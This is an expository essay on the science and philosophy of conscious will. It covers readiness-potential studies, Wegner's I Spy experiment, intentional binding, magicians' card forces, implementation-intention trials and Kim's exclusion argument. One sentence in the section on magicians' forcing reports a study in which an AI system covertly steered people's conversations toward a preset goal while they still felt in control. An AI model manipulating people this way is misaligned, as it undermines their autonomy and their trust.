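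The lateralised readiness potential, a later signal of preparation in the half of the motor cortex that controls the hand in use, did not differ between the two conditions. Participants were therefore preparing to press a key in both, so the early potential cannot simply be a sign of that preparation.

Maoz and colleagues explained this by extending the accumulator model. They proposed that one accumulator weighs how much a person values each option, while another, in the supplementary motor area, mostly adds up noise. In their model, when a choice matters, the movement starts once the value accumulator reaches its threshold. Activity in the noise accumulator could be at any level at that moment, so averaging across trials produces hardly any ramp. The model matched their recordings, but they had built it to account for those recordings.

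Maoz and colleagues did not ask participants when they became aware of deciding, partly because timing the decision with a clock can change the readiness potential. So the study does not show that people decide consciously when a choice matters. The researchers stress that some brain activity must lead up to meaningful decisions, and that denying this would amount to dualism. But they argue that the readiness potential is not evidence of what that activity is, or of whether people are aware of it.

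Other studies have found the opposite pattern, with a larger potential before deliberate actions than before arbitrary ones. Fong, Garrett and colleagues (2026) cite such studies in *Tracing the neural trajectories of evidence accumulation and motor preparation processes*. Their own experiment compared free choices with forced ones. Forty-nine adults imagined that they were collecting balloons for a party and saw a balloon in one or two colours. They chose a colour if there were two, and had to take the one shown if there was only one. In both cases they pressed the same key with the same finger as soon as they had decided, and indicated the colour only afterwards, so deciding on a colour was separate from choosing which finger to move.

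Free choices took 1.10 seconds on average and forced ones 0.86, but the researchers found no reliable difference between the brain signals for the two before the keypress. A positive signal over the back of the head rose more steeply when people decided quickly, but it reached about the same height whether they were quick or slow. One would expect this if people gather evidence up to a fixed threshold, and psychologists had already found the same pattern in visual judgements.

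By contrast, the readiness potential over the left motor cortex, which controls the right hand, began at a fairly constant time before the keypress however long the decision took. Fong and colleagues therefore think it reflects a late step that releases the movement. They saw no typical potential at the top of the head, but this might be because participants used only one hand, or because the recordings were processed to separate signals from neighbouring areas. It is therefore unclear whether their result supports Maoz and colleagues.

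Free choices are not necessarily an illusion, even if they use the same machinery as forced ones. When participants chose a colour, the evidence their brains added up could have been their own preferences, and compatibilists would call that choosing for a reason. Fong and colleagues did not ask participants when they became conscious of their choice, so the experiment provides no evidence about timing relative to awareness. Choosing a balloon for an imaginary party is also very different from the decisions people usually have in mind when they argue about free will.

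### What remains of claim A

Claim A could still be true of Libet's movements, since the classic view has not been refuted and some kind of preparation probably occurs before the threshold. But anyone who relies on the readiness potential now has to show that its start marks a decision, and the click and donation experiments make that harder.

It is also no longer clear which event should count as the start of an action. *Timing and awareness of movement decisions*, a 2013 review, collected the times at which different brain signals begin to change before a movement. It attributes the wide variation in these times to the signals capturing different stages of making a decision. If a decision develops over a second or more, there may be no single answer to whether the brain or the person comes first.

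On the accumulator model, brain activity that a person is not aware of does help determine when she moves. Schurger and colleagues describe someone who reaches for a cup of coffee while reading a newspaper. She put the cup there because she meant to drink the coffee, but nothing she intended explains why she reaches at that moment and not half a second later. Few people would be disturbed to learn that neural noise determined the exact timing.

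Her intention to drink the coffee matters much more in the model than the noise does. The corresponding intention in Libet's task is to move at some point in the trial, and the push I represents it. If we set I to zero and leave everything else the same, activity rests at 0 instead of 0.22, three standard deviations below the threshold. It would then be above the threshold about a thousandth of the time instead of a fifth, so she would hardly ever move. The model doesn't specify whether the intention has to be conscious to have this effect.

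Claim A requires a moment when the brain has committed to an action but the person does not yet know it. The best candidate is now the threshold crossing, about 150 milliseconds before the button press. People report the urge at almost the same time, and their reports are too imprecise for Libet's method to show which comes first.

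## How well the feeling of agency tracks who caused an action

According to Claim B, the feeling of agency comes from an inference that people make without noticing. If so, changing the evidence a person has should change the feeling, even when the real cause of the action stays the same. Wegner and Wheatley tried to do this in their I Spy experiment, in which two people controlled one pointer.

### The I Spy experiment

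The idea for the experiment came from the Ouija board, on which several people rest their fingers on a pointer and nobody is sure who is moving it. Fifty-one students took part, each with a partner who posed as another student but worked for the experimenters.

1. The two sat facing each other and put their fingertips on opposite sides of a small board on top of a computer mouse. By moving the board in slow circles, they moved a cursor around a picture of about 50 small objects, such as a dinosaur, a swan and a car.
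2. After about 30 seconds, the student heard ten seconds of music through her headphones, which meant that it was time to stop the cursor.
3. She also heard single words, such as "swan". She believed that they were a mild distraction and that her partner was hearing different ones.
4. The partner in fact heard only instructions. On most trials, these were to let the student make the stop. On four trials, the partner steered the cursor to a particular object and stopped it there.
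5. The student heard the name of that object 30 seconds before the forced stop, 5 seconds before it, 1 second before it or 1 second after it.
6. After every stop, she marked a point on a line between "I allowed the stop to happen" and "I intended to make the stop". The experimenters converted this to a score from 0 to 100.

On average, students rated their feeling of intention at 52 for forced stops and 56 for stops their partner left to them. Ratings for forced stops were higher when students heard the word 5 seconds or 1 second before the stop than when they heard it 30 seconds before or 1 second after. Reimer (2020), in *Against the Illusory Will Hypothesis*, puts the rating at up to 65 when the word came 1 second before. The partner steered the cursor for every forced stop, so the timing of the word changed how far students felt they had intended the stop without changing who caused it.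 Wegner's priority principle predicts this effect.

The statistical evidence is weak. Each student made only one forced stop at each interval, and the experimenters excluded trials on which the partner failed to force the stop. This left usable scores from between 27 and 40 students at each interval, and only eight students had usable scores at all four. The analysis had to assume that scores were missing at random, and the effect of timing was only modestly significant.

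### Whose hand moved the pointer?

Reimer doubts that the students were judging the power of their thoughts. Both people kept their hands on the board throughout, each pushing and giving way to the other's pushes. A student asked how far she intended a stop could reasonably have taken this to mean how much her hand had contributed. She could not tell exactly how much, because she did not know whether her partner was leading or following. Reimer adds that someone who acts alone either intends the action or does not, but these students gave both kinds of stop a score near the middle. The philosopher Sven Walter had already remarked that if 100 means "I intended to make the stop", the students' own stops should have scored about 100, not 56.

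Reimer is probably right about what the students were judging, but that doesn't explain why the timing of the word mattered. Even if they were estimating their hand's contribution, hearing "swan" just before the stop raised their estimate, which is the kind of inference claim B describes.

Alternatively, the students may really have helped steer the cursor. Some said afterwards that they had searched the picture for the objects they heard named. Wegner and Wheatley checked whether the words drew students towards objects when the partner was not steering. The cursor stopped an average of 7.60 centimetres from an object when the student had heard its name, and 7.83 centimetres away when she had heard the name of something not in the picture, which is not a reliable difference. So hearing a name was not enough to make students steer towards the object. But a student already looking for the swan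 might still have pushed a little harder once her partner began to steer towards it, and her higher score would then be partly correct.

Wegner offered an everyday example of the same illusion. He once moved the joystick of a video game in a toy shop, believing he controlled the monkey hopping over barrels on the screen, but the machine was only playing its demonstration. The philosopher Timothy O'Connor objected that Wegner was right that he had acted, since he did move the joystick, but wrong about what the joystick did. People could be very reliable about their own movements and still make many mistakes about the results.

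Direct replications of I Spy are hard to find, and most further support comes from experiments with other designs. In *Everyday Magical Powers*, by Pronin, Wegner and colleagues, participants who were led to think ill of another person were more likely to believe that they had harmed that person with a voodoo hex. Spectators who first had positive thoughts about someone's basketball shots were more likely to believe that they had contributed to his success. These participants were judging their effect on somebody else, which is different from feeling that they had moved their own hand. Wegner also worked on both this paper and I Spy, so an independent test of I Spy would be useful.

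People also make the opposite mistake and credit others with actions they caused themselves. Wegner and Wheatley describe experiments in which students rested their fingers on "yes" and "no" keys with a partner's fingers on top. The students were asked to sense the partner's unconscious muscle movements and press the keys on the partner's behalf to answer easy questions, such as whether Washington, DC is the capital of the United States. The partner had heard no questions and made no relevant movements, yet the students answered 87 per cent of the questions correctly and credited the partner with 37 per cent of the influence on the answers. They gave the partner some of the credit because the partner was another plausible cause.

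### Intentional binding

Asking people how much they intended something has a drawback, because the question may prompt them to work out an answer they had not felt beforehand. Haggard, Clark and Kalogeras (2002), in *Voluntary action and conscious awareness*, described an effect that seemed to reveal the feeling without any question about it. Nine participants watched a clock like Libet's and reported when things happened. In some blocks they judged a single event, which could be:

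- a key that they pressed when they liked
- a twitch of the hand, which the experimenters produced with a magnetic pulse over the motor cortex
- the click of a sham pulse, which the experimenters aimed at another part of the brain and which moved nothing
- a tone

In other blocks, the keypress, twitch or click came 250 milliseconds before a tone, and participants judged when one of the two events occurred. The table shows how many milliseconds earlier or later they judged each event to be, compared with when it occurred alone.

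| What came before the tone | Shift in that event | Shift in the tone | Change in the apparent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary keypress | 15 later | 46 earlier | 61 shorter |
| Twitch from a magnetic pulse | 27 earlier | 31 later | 58 longer |
| Click of a sham pulse | 7 earlier | 8 earlier | 1 shorter |

After a voluntary keypress, people perceived the action and its effect as closer together in time than they were. Haggard and colleagues called this "intentional binding" and suggested that the brain has a specific process for linking intentional actions to their effects. They thought the interval might seem longer after a twitch because the mind does the opposite, separating events that the person could not have linked by acting. Many researchers then adopted binding as an implicit measure of the sense of agency.

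But a twitch differs from a keypress in more than the missing intention. It surprises the person, who cannot predict when it will come and has no reason to think it causes a tone. Any of these differences could have changed how long the interval seemed.

### Is it intention or causation?

If binding depends on intention, it should disappear when something other than a person causes the effect. Buehner (2012), in *Understanding the Past, Predicting the Future*, compared actions with mechanical causes and found binding after both. In one experiment, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Causation Warps Our Perception of Time*, participants predicted when a light would flash. They expected the flash equally early whether they or a machine caused it, and later when they had no cause to go by.

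In a virtual reality experiment by Keisuke Suzuki and colleagues, volunteers either pressed a button themselves or kept still while they saw the virtual hand press it and felt the touch of the button. The second condition lacked only the intention to move and the feeling of the limb moving, according to the team's NeuroBanter blog post, *Intentional binding without intentional action* (2019). The team found as much binding with the fake movement as with the real one. Kong, Aberkane and colleagues (2024), in *No evidence in favor of the existence of "intentional" binding*, also found no more binding for voluntary movements than for passive ones, though both produced more than an external event did.

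Tanaka (2024), in *Evaluating the Bayesian causal inference model of intentional binding through computational modeling*, explains how a belief about causes could shorten the perceived interval between a keypress and a tone. The brain estimates how likely it is that the key caused the tone. It then combines the interval it senses with its expectation of how quickly effects follow causes, using the same weighting rule as cue integration.

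Suppose that a tone comes 250 milliseconds after a woman presses a key, and that her sense of the interval has a noise of 80 milliseconds. She expects effects to be immediate, give or take 160 milliseconds. The weight of her expectation is

(1/160²) / (1/160² + 1/80²) = 0.2

so the interval seems to last 0.8 × 250 + 0.2 × 0 = 200 milliseconds, which is 50 too short. If she thinks there is only an even chance that the key caused the tone, and treats the two as connected on half the trials, her average estimate will be 225. Nothing in the calculation depends on who or what pressed the key.

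Tanaka tested 12 models on 76 people who did the clock task online. Causal models of this kind generally fitted best, and the fitted values suggested that people do expect their actions to have immediate effects. Binding was also stronger with a delay of 500 milliseconds than with 250, as the calculation above predicts. But in a second experiment by Haggard and colleagues, the tone's shift shrank from 97 milliseconds to 11 as the delay grew from 250 to 650. The model can explain this too, since a long delay may make people doubt that the key caused the tone, but a theory that can explain either result is harder to test.

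Intention may still make some difference. *Intentional binding decreases during learning* (Seghezzi, Parés-Pujolràs and Haggard, 2025) cites a 2019 meta-analysis that found effects of both intentional action and other factors, notably predictability. It also cites a recent replication attempt that failed to reproduce a sceptical finding. In *Age-related differences in temporal binding and the influence of action body parts*, 27 older adults showed strong binding even when a machine moved their finger or toe, but 17 young adults did not. The older adults may have relied more on their beliefs about what caused the tone.

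The most direct evidence for a role of intention comes from *Neuronal responses in the human primary motor cortex*, an experiment with one person who had a brain–machine interface. A computer detected the intention to move from brain activity and stimulated the muscles electrically to close the hand. The researchers could therefore close the hand without any intention, or detect an intention and leave the hand still. The participant judged the movement to have happened 526 milliseconds early when it followed an intention, and 355 milliseconds early when the researchers triggered it. The intention therefore made the movement seem earlier, closer to the intention itself. It did not change when the tone seemed to occur, though, and the shift of the tone towards the action is the larger part of the effect that Haggard and colleagues found.

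### Does binding agree with what people report?

A good implicit measure of agency should usually agree with what people say about their control. Seghezzi and colleagues found that some studies report a clear correlation between the two and others a weak or inconsistent one.

Their own experiments tracked binding while participants, playing farmers, learned the best moment to press a key and harvest a crop. A tone followed each press, and participants estimated the delay between the two before finding out whether they had pressed too early or too late. Binding fell as they learned, although people usually report more control as they get better at a task. It fell only when the feedback was imprecise but stable and the tone had nothing to do with the task. Participants may have lost interest in the uninformative tone, in which case the drop is poor evidence of how much control they felt.

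Woolford and Suzuki (2026), in *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency*, used a set-up that resembles I Spy. Two people on either side of a screen each held a motorised arm, and a shared cursor sat midway between their positions. They could feel each other's pull as they guided the cursor to a virtual button, which triggered a tone. They also did the task alone and with a computer partner. Binding did not differ overall between the three conditions. When two humans worked together, those who reported more agency also showed more binding, and their movements suggested that one partner led and the other followed. There was no such relationship with a computer partner. Woolford and Suzuki conclude that binding mainly reflects how well people can predict what they will sense.

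Binding is also a poor guide to any one person's feeling of agency. *Intentional binding*, a conference abstract, reports the usual average effects in two data sets, but 15 of 35 people in one and 11 of 20 in the other had a shift in the wrong direction for either the action or the tone. If binding did not exist and the two shifts were independent, about three-quarters of people would show at least one wrong shift by chance. The actual figures, 43 and 55 per cent, are lower, but still too high for a measure that is supposed to detect a feeling nearly everyone has. Render, Eisenbarth and colleagues (2024), in *Arousal, interindividual differences and temporal binding a psychophysiological study*, note that the shifts of the action and the tone do not correlate with each other, and that different implicit measures of agency do not seem to capture the same thing.

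This weakens binding as evidence about agency, but it does not count against claim B. If beliefs about causes can change the perceived time of a keypress, some of the experience of acting depends on inference. But binding can't show whether the person felt in control or actually was.

### Choices that a magician has made

Magicians use a technique called forcing to make people feel responsible for outcomes they did not determine. Pailhès and Kuhn (2020) tested one example, the Criss-Cross force, in *The apparent action causation*.

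1. The magician puts the card she wants on top of the deck.
2. The spectator cuts the deck wherever he likes and puts the top part on the table.
3. The magician lays the bottom part across it, as if to mark the place.
4. She chats for a moment, lifts off the upper pile and tells him to take "his" card from the pile beneath.

The forced card was on top of the deck from the start, so a participant would have got it wherever he cut. In the first experiment, 30 of the 60 participants received the forced card. The other 30 received the card they had cut to, because the experimenter crossed the piles the other way round. Only 2 of the 30 people with a forced card realised what had happened. Participants rated their control over the card at 46.8 out of 100 on average, with no sign of a difference between the groups.

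The trick worked just as well without the delay and the distraction, though magicians whom Pailhès and Kuhn surveyed thought it relied on them. Even when the experimenters numbered the backs of the cards, so that anyone could see that the forced card had been on top all along, only 5 of 30 people noticed. When they left out the crossing of the piles and simply pointed to the original top card, 14 of 30 noticed. Many participants misremembered how the experimenter had handled the cards. Pailhès and Kuhn think these participants had replaced an odd procedure with the familiar one, in which people get the card they cut to.

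Participants were mistaken about what the experimenter did with the cards. They were right that they had cut the deck where they liked, and they rated their freedom to do so at 78.3. Their control ratings are also hard to interpret. Some participants gave low ratings because the experimenter had told them which card to take or because they could not see its face, but both reasons applied equally to people who really had determined their card.

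Other forces affect the choice itself. In the Classic Force, the magician moves the cards so that the one she wants reaches the spectator's fingers just as he picks. This worked 45 per cent of the time in a study that Pailhès and Kuhn cite. In the Visual Force, she flicks through the deck while he picks a card in his mind, and shows him one card for slightly longer than the rest. In another study, 98 per cent of people chose that card. In both cases, people whose choice the magician steered still reported choosing freely.

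A spectator whom a magician has steered towards a card is right to feel that he picked it, but wrong if he also feels that nothing steered him. A compatibilist could add that he would probably have picked another card if he had had a reason to. Toida (2026) builds a theory on a similar distinction in *Forced Yet Free*, separating agency over a decision, over a bodily movement and over its outcome. The Criss-Cross force removes the spectator's control over the outcome but not over the decision or the movement. When a magician places a card where it is easiest to reach, the spectator still compares the cards and takes one, but he is more likely to take that card because of its position. Toida argues that intentional binding cannot show whether people feel that a decision was their own, because it concerns only the link between an action and its effect.

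Toida's paper is theoretical, with no new experiment, but Toida does specify what would refute the theory. It would be wrong if people's sense of having decided always fell as the steering grew stronger, whatever the technique. Toida cites one study that goes against this simple relationship. Wen and colleagues (2026) had an AI system use forcing techniques to steer conversations towards a preset goal, and the people it steered still reported fairly high levels of agency.

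### How often is the feeling wrong?

These experiments show when people are likely to misjudge what they caused. People tend to overestimate their role when a fitting thought came just before the event, when they expected their action to have that effect, or when they could not see how the result came about. They tend to underestimate it when somebody else seems a likely cause. Mistakes are more common about a shared movement or a distant result than about whether they moved their own hand, though the table-turners in Faraday's experiment got even that wrong.

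None of this tells us how often people make such mistakes in ordinary life. Suppose that a share q of a person's actions happen in misleading conditions, where she is wrong at a rate m, and that she is wrong at a rate n the rest of the time. Her overall error rate is

qm + (1 − q)n

Experiments like I Spy tell us something about how often people misjudge whether they caused an action when conditions are misleading. Suppose someone is wrong half the time in those conditions and one time in a thousand otherwise. If one in a thousand of her actions happens in misleading conditions, she will be wrong about 1.5 times in a thousand, but if one in five does, she will be wrong about one time in ten. The experimental result is the same in both cases, but her overall error rate depends almost entirely on how often misleading conditions occur, which laboratory experiments can't measure.

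Even m depends on the situation, rather than being a fixed property of people. Experimenters and magicians design situations that remove or fake the clues people usually rely on, and they keep the designs that work. The Classic Force succeeds less than half as often as the Visual Force because it is a less reliable trick, not because the people it is used on have a better sense of agency. Error rates in these situations therefore measure how well the tricks work, but not how often people misjudge their agency in everyday life.

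The argument does not show that everyday errors are rare, and nobody seems to have measured how common they are. To do so, researchers would have to know what caused each event in a large, representative sample from people's lives. Misleading conditions also occur outside laboratories, as when people press lift buttons that do nothing, work on projects with colleagues, or take credit for results that arrive months later. In situations like these, q may be quite large.

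Researchers can also test people without deceiving them. In *Metacognition bridges experiences and beliefs in sense of agency*, Veillette, Ho and Nusbaum (2024) gave 195 people an online task in which two dots moved around a screen for four seconds, and participants had to say which dot their mouse influenced. The researchers considered trials on which the mouse determined 25 per cent of the dot's path easy enough to use as attention checks. They made the other trials harder until each person was right 75 per cent of the time, so that figure doesn't estimate how accurate people normally are. But the task shows that most people can recognise their own influence when it is only a fraction of what they usually have over a cursor.

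In all these tests, the question is whether the person, rather than a partner, a machine or a magician, caused something. As with the comparator, a correct answer doesn't show whether her conscious intention helped cause it.

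## Do conscious intentions change what people do?

According to claim C, conscious states do not cause actions. Wegner suggested testing this by comparing how people behave with and without a conscious intention. Psychologists have made such comparisons hundreds of times, mostly for practical purposes such as getting people to exercise or see a doctor.

People's stated intentions account for 28 per cent of the variation in what they do, according to Prestwich and colleagues (2015). But this correlation could arise even if intentions had no influence on behaviour. For example, a woman with plenty of free time may be more likely both to intend to exercise and to do it. Webb and Sheeran (2006) therefore collected 47 experiments in which researchers had strengthened some people's intentions. On average, intentions rose by about two-thirds of a standard deviation and behaviour by about one-third,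 though whatever strengthened the intentions might also have changed behaviour in some other way.

### Plans of the form "when X happens, I will do Y"

The psychologist Peter Gollwitzer studies implementation intentions, whose effects are easier to isolate. An implementation intention links a situation to a response, such as "When my colleagues go for coffee at eleven, I will make tea." A goal intention specifies only a result, such as "I want to drink less coffee." If two groups have the same goal but only one makes such a plan, a difference in what they do probably comes from the plan.

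Sheeran and Orbell (2000) tested whether implementation intentions increased attendance for cervical cancer screening among 114 women at a rural English medical practice.

1. The women filled in a questionnaire about screening.
2. Women in the planning group, whom the researchers chose at random, also read that they were more likely to go if they decided when and where. They wrote down when, where and how they would make an appointment.
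3. The researchers checked medical records to see who attended within three months of being invited.

In the planning group, 92 per cent attended, compared with 69 per cent of the others. If the groups were about equal in size, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference is roughly 9 to 37 percentage points, so the benefit was probably real but could have been much smaller than the observed 23 points. The Behavioral Scientist's *Implementation Intentions* notes that both groups were already highly motivated, and that only half the women who received a questionnaire returned it. The plan seems to have helped women do what they already wanted to do.

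Planning may not help people who lack motivation. Wilding and colleagues (2023) report that a later trial of the same instructions, among Irish women who had missed earlier screenings, did not replicate the result. Sheeran, Webb and Gollwitzer (2005) found that plans helped people complete a goal only if they were strongly committed to it.

Larger trials outside the laboratory have had mixed results. Before Pennsylvania's 2008 presidential primary, David Nickerson and Todd Rogers studied 287,228 registered Democrats. Callers asked some of them whether they intended to vote, when they would go, where they would come from and what they would be doing beforehand. Turnout was 43.8 per cent among people assigned to these calls and 42.9 per cent among people who received no call. Many people assigned to a call never answered the phone, and the estimated effect on those who did was 4.1 percentage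 points. But a call without the planning questions might also have raised turnout.

*The Limits of Simple Implementation Intentions* describes a trial with 877 members of a private gym. Some chose the days and times they would exercise over the next two weeks, and others recorded when they had exercised in the previous two. The planners did not go more often than the others. Perhaps one appointment is easier to plan than a routine, or perhaps "Thursday at six" is a poor cue because nothing happens at six to remind people.

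### How large is the effect?

Psychologists usually report such results as an effect size, d, the difference between two groups' averages measured in standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the chance that a randomly chosen planner does better than a randomly chosen non-planner is Φ(d/√2), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. If planning made no difference, this chance would be 50 per cent.

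*Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement* (Gollwitzer and Sheeran, 2006) is a meta-analysis of 94 tests. *The when and how of planning* (Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer, 2025) extended this to 642 tests, including effects on thoughts and feelings as well as behaviour.

| Estimate | Tests | d | Chance that a planner does better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006, reaching a goal | 94 | 0.65 | 68% |
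| 2025, all outcomes | 642 | 0.36 | 60% |
| 2025, behaviour only | 301 | 0.27 | 58% |
| 2025, all outcomes, trim-and-fill correction | 642 | 0.35 | 60% |
| 2025, all outcomes, robust Bayesian correction | 642 | 0.15 | 54% |

The last two rows correct for publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish studies that find an effect over those that don't. Trim-and-fill looks for a lopsided pattern in the results and adds the studies that seem to be missing. Robust Bayesian meta-analysis averages many models of how results come to be published, including models in which the true effect is zero. *Closer to Zero Does Not Mean Closer to the Truth*, a post on the blog Replication Index, argues that this method pulls real effects towards zero, partly because it gives weight to models with no effect. The true average probably lies between the two corrected figures.

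In the 2025 analysis, plans in a strict "if X, then Y" form also had larger effects (d = 0.43) than looser ones (0.29). In *A systematic review and meta-analysis on the effectiveness of if-then plans*, Melum and Martiny-Huenger (2026) object that the strict group consisted largely of laboratory studies in which researchers supplied the plan. They pooled 12 comparisons from everyday life, covering 2,399 adults who were trying to eat more fruit and vegetables. By their own reports, people with strict plans ate about 0.3 of a portion more a day than people who had received other encouragement, which is a small gain. *The effectiveness of implementation intentions in children* (Breitwieser and Reinelt, 2026) found an average effect of 0.31 across 42 studies.

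Whether d is 0.15 or 0.65 matters a great deal to anyone trying to change behaviour, but much less for claim C. If conscious plans never contributed to action, the true effect should be zero, and even the lowest estimate in the table has a 95 per cent interval of 0.08 to 0.22, which excludes zero.

### Mele's argument

Alfred Mele used these experiments against Wegner in his 2009 book *Effective Intentions*. One of his examples is a small study in which researchers asked recovering drug addicts to write a short CV by the end of the day. In the morning, half of them decided when and where they would write it, and the other half decided when and where they would have lunch. In the first group, 80 per cent wrote the CV in time, and nobody in the second group did. Both groups made a plan, so the difference must have come from what they planned. Mele argues that such results would be hard to explain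 if conscious intentions never helped cause the actions they concern.

If Marvan is right that Wegner never denied this, Wegner could have accepted the results, which come from the comparison he proposed. But they count against his stronger claims, such as when he likens intentions to turn signals. A car turns whether or not its signal is on, but the addicts who had not planned to write a CV did not write one.

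A sceptic could point out that the plans seem to work by making conscious decisions unnecessary later. Gollwitzer proposes that a plan makes the situation easier to notice and links it in memory to the response, which then follows almost automatically. In a 2009 experiment, Ute Bayer and colleagues flashed the situation from people's plans on a screen too briefly for them to see it consciously, and they still responded faster. So when the woman's colleagues stand up at eleven, she may be filling the kettle before she has thought about it.

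That limits Mele's conclusion to distal intentions but does not undermine it. An alarm rings at seven because someone set it, even though they are asleep when it rings. Her plan about tea could likewise have shaped what she did without being in her mind at the time.

Evidence about proximal intentions is much thinner. Marvan cites a 2013 experiment in which Zschorlich and Köhling asked people to form a strong intention to bend or straighten the left wrist without moving it, then applied a magnetic pulse to the motor cortex. When people had formed an intention, the pulse moved the wrist in the intended direction. When they had not, it weakly activated the muscles for both directions and produced almost no movement. Intending a movement evidently prepares the motor system for that particular movement. But people told to intend a movement may also prepare it unconsciously, and the experiment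 cannot separate the effect of the conscious intention from that of the unconscious preparation.

### What people do without awareness

Other research suggests that people can do a good deal without conscious guidance. A patient known as D.F. lost the ability to recognise shapes after carbon monoxide poisoning. She could not turn a card to match the angle of a slot. But when Melvyn Goodale, David Milner and their colleagues asked her to post the card through the slot, she turned it to the right angle as her hand approached. Her vision guided her hand using information she could not report.

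Some psychologists have proposed that people can pursue goals without being aware of them. In 2001 John Bargh and colleagues, including Gollwitzer, gave students a word-search puzzle that contained words such as "win" and "succeed". These students found more words in later puzzles than students whose first puzzle contained neutral words. Bargh concluded that the words had activated a goal of doing well. In a related experiment from 1996, students who had unscrambled sentences containing words about old age took about a second longer than a control group to walk down a corridor of roughly ten metres.

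Other researchers have had trouble repeating these findings. Christine Harris and colleagues tried the puzzle experiment twice in 2013 and found no effect. Stéphane Doyen and colleagues repeated the walking experiment in 2012 with infrared sensors instead of a stopwatch, and participants did not slow down. In a second experiment, participants who had read the words about old age walked more slowly only when the person testing them expected them to, perhaps because that person unknowingly gave them cues.

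A 2016 meta-analysis by Evan Weingarten and colleagues still found an average effect of about a third of a standard deviation across 133 studies of such priming. That is about as large as the effect of implementation intentions before correction, and publication bias could have inflated both estimates. The case for plans is stronger for two reasons. Some of the trials used medical or voting records, and it is easier to explain why deciding when to book would help people who want to be screened than why the word "win" in a puzzle would make anyone try harder.

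Even if every priming study had succeeded, claim C would not follow, because showing that people can act without a conscious intention does not show that conscious intentions have no effect when people do have them. D.F. guided her hand to the slot without consciously perceiving its angle, but she still had to understand the request and decide to go along with it. To support claim C, researchers would need to find that people do equally well with and without conscious intentions in the cases where conscious intentions seem to help. The planning studies found that people did better with them.

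### The epiphenomenalist's reply

A woman at the English medical practice who wrote down when she would book her appointment experienced making a plan. Her brain also changed, or she would not have remembered the plan. Epiphenomenalists think the change in her brain caused her to attend the appointment, and that the experience was a by-product, like Huxley's steam whistle.

An engineer could test Huxley's claim about the whistle by plugging it and checking that the train still runs. Nobody can run the same test on an experience, because nobody knows how to remove one without changing the brain. Studies in which people stop a movement at the last moment have the same problem, since a conscious veto also comes with brain activity.

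This reply protects only some versions of claim C. Experiments can count against the modular version, on which the brain system behind conscious intentions does not feed into the system that produces action. They cannot count against the version on which the brain processes behind conscious plans do produce action but the experience adds nothing to them.

### Kim's exclusion argument

The most influential argument that the experience adds nothing is Jaegwon Kim's, which List tried to answer with his example of the boiling glass. Kim argues against the view that mental states depend on the brain but are not identical to any physical state.

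1. The woman's intention to drink coffee is not identical to any physical state of her brain.
2. Every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause.
3. The movement of her arm is a physical event that has a cause, so it has a sufficient physical cause, presumably activity in her brain.
4. Events do not have two separate sufficient causes, except in rare coincidences, as when two assassins' bullets hit a victim at the same moment.
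5. So her intention does not cause her arm to move.

Hohwy (2004) wrote in *The Experience of Mental Causation* that an enormous number of people had tried to reconcile mental causes with a world where physical causes are sufficient, and that no one had yet succeeded. Hohwy recalls the philosopher Jerry Fodor's remark that if mental causation is not real, "it's the end of the world".

Kim thought that intentions do affect what people do, and he rejected the first premise as it applies to intentions and beliefs. We identify an intention by its role, such as arising from desires and leading to action, so whichever brain state plays that role is the intention, not a separate cause competing with it. Kim thought this would not work for the felt quality of experiences, such as the taste of coffee, because we do not identify a taste by what it does. If he was right, the woman's intention moves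 her arm, and only the feeling of having that intention might have no effect.

Philosophers who accept the first premise usually dispute the fourth. The two assassins acted separately, and either could have missed. The woman's intention depends on her brain activity, so it is not a separate cause that happens to act at the same time. This seems right, but it doesn't explain what the intention contributes to her action.

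### Causes as things that make a difference

The philosopher James Woodward's interventionist theory holds that, roughly, X causes Y if changing X would change Y, provided that the change in X does not affect Y by some separate route. By this standard, randomised trials are a good way to find causes, and forming a plan caused some women to attend screening.

Kim's defender will say that the trial also changed participants' brains, and ask whether the plan would have had any effect if their brains had stayed the same. Interventionists reply that this question makes no sense if the plan depends on the brain as temperature depends on the motion of molecules. We can't raise water's temperature while its molecules move exactly as before, but we still accept that raising its temperature makes it boil.

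Michael Baumgartner objected that Woodward's original definition did make this demand, because it required an intervention to hold fixed all other causes of Y, including the brain state. Woodward then revised the definition to exempt whatever X consists in or depends on. Any definition without such an exception would also imply that temperature has no effects, which is a reason to accept the revision even though critics may suspect that he made it to get the answer he wanted.

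The comparison with temperature is least helpful against Huxley's kind of epiphenomenalism. A physicist who knows how all the molecules are moving can work out the temperature from that alone. Epiphenomenalists who think that experience is something over and above the brain deny that anyone could work out an experience from brain activity in this way. They think a law of nature connects the two, as one connects low air pressure to a falling barometer. If so, it makes sense to ask what would happen if the experience changed and the brain did not, just as we can ask what would happen if someone pushed the barometer's needle. Their answer is that the person's arm would move as before. Interventionism therefore helps people who think that experience is nothing over and above the brain's activity, but it can't persuade anyone who denies that.

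Hohwy doubts that this debate covers everything people value about mental causation. He imagines a world in which everyone has delusions of control, so that people's intentions cause their movements but each person believes somebody else is responsible. Their intentions would pass Woodward's test, but few of them would care that they did. We also want to be aware of our reasons, have some say in which ones we act on, and usually be right about what we caused. The planning experiments support only part of this, because a plan can work by leaving the person little to decide when it is time to act.

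### Why do people talk about consciousness?

One argument against epiphenomenalism requires no experiment. People talk about their experiences, and talking is an action.

1. Huxley wrote that he had conscious experiences, and writing is a movement of the hand.
2. If experiences cause nothing, Huxley's experiences were not among the causes of what he wrote.
3. So a Huxley with the same brain and no experiences at all would have written the same essay.
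4. It is then hard to see how his experiences could have been his evidence for what he wrote about them.

Epiphenomenalists can reply that the same brain activity causes both the experience and the report. A falling barometer is good evidence of a coming storm because a drop in air pressure causes both. In the same way, a person's reports could be reliable even if her experiences have no influence on them. The philosopher David Chalmers, who accepts that a duplicate of him without consciousness would say the same things he does, adds that people know about their own experiences directly, not because the experiences cause their beliefs.

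The barometer is a poor model in one respect, because people know it is reliable from having also watched the weather. Nobody can check a person's reports against her experiences in this way. On the epiphenomenalist's view, even her own thoughts about the experiences are products of her brain that the experiences did not affect. Chalmers's direct knowledge would have to make up for the missing check, but if it makes no difference to what anyone says or remembers, it is hard to know what it consists of.

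This argument is also a problem for anyone who cites Libet in support of claim C. His W judgements are reports of experiences, so using them to time an experience assumes either that the experience affected the report or that a common cause made the two match. The first assumption contradicts claim C, and the second needs support that Libet's data cannot provide.

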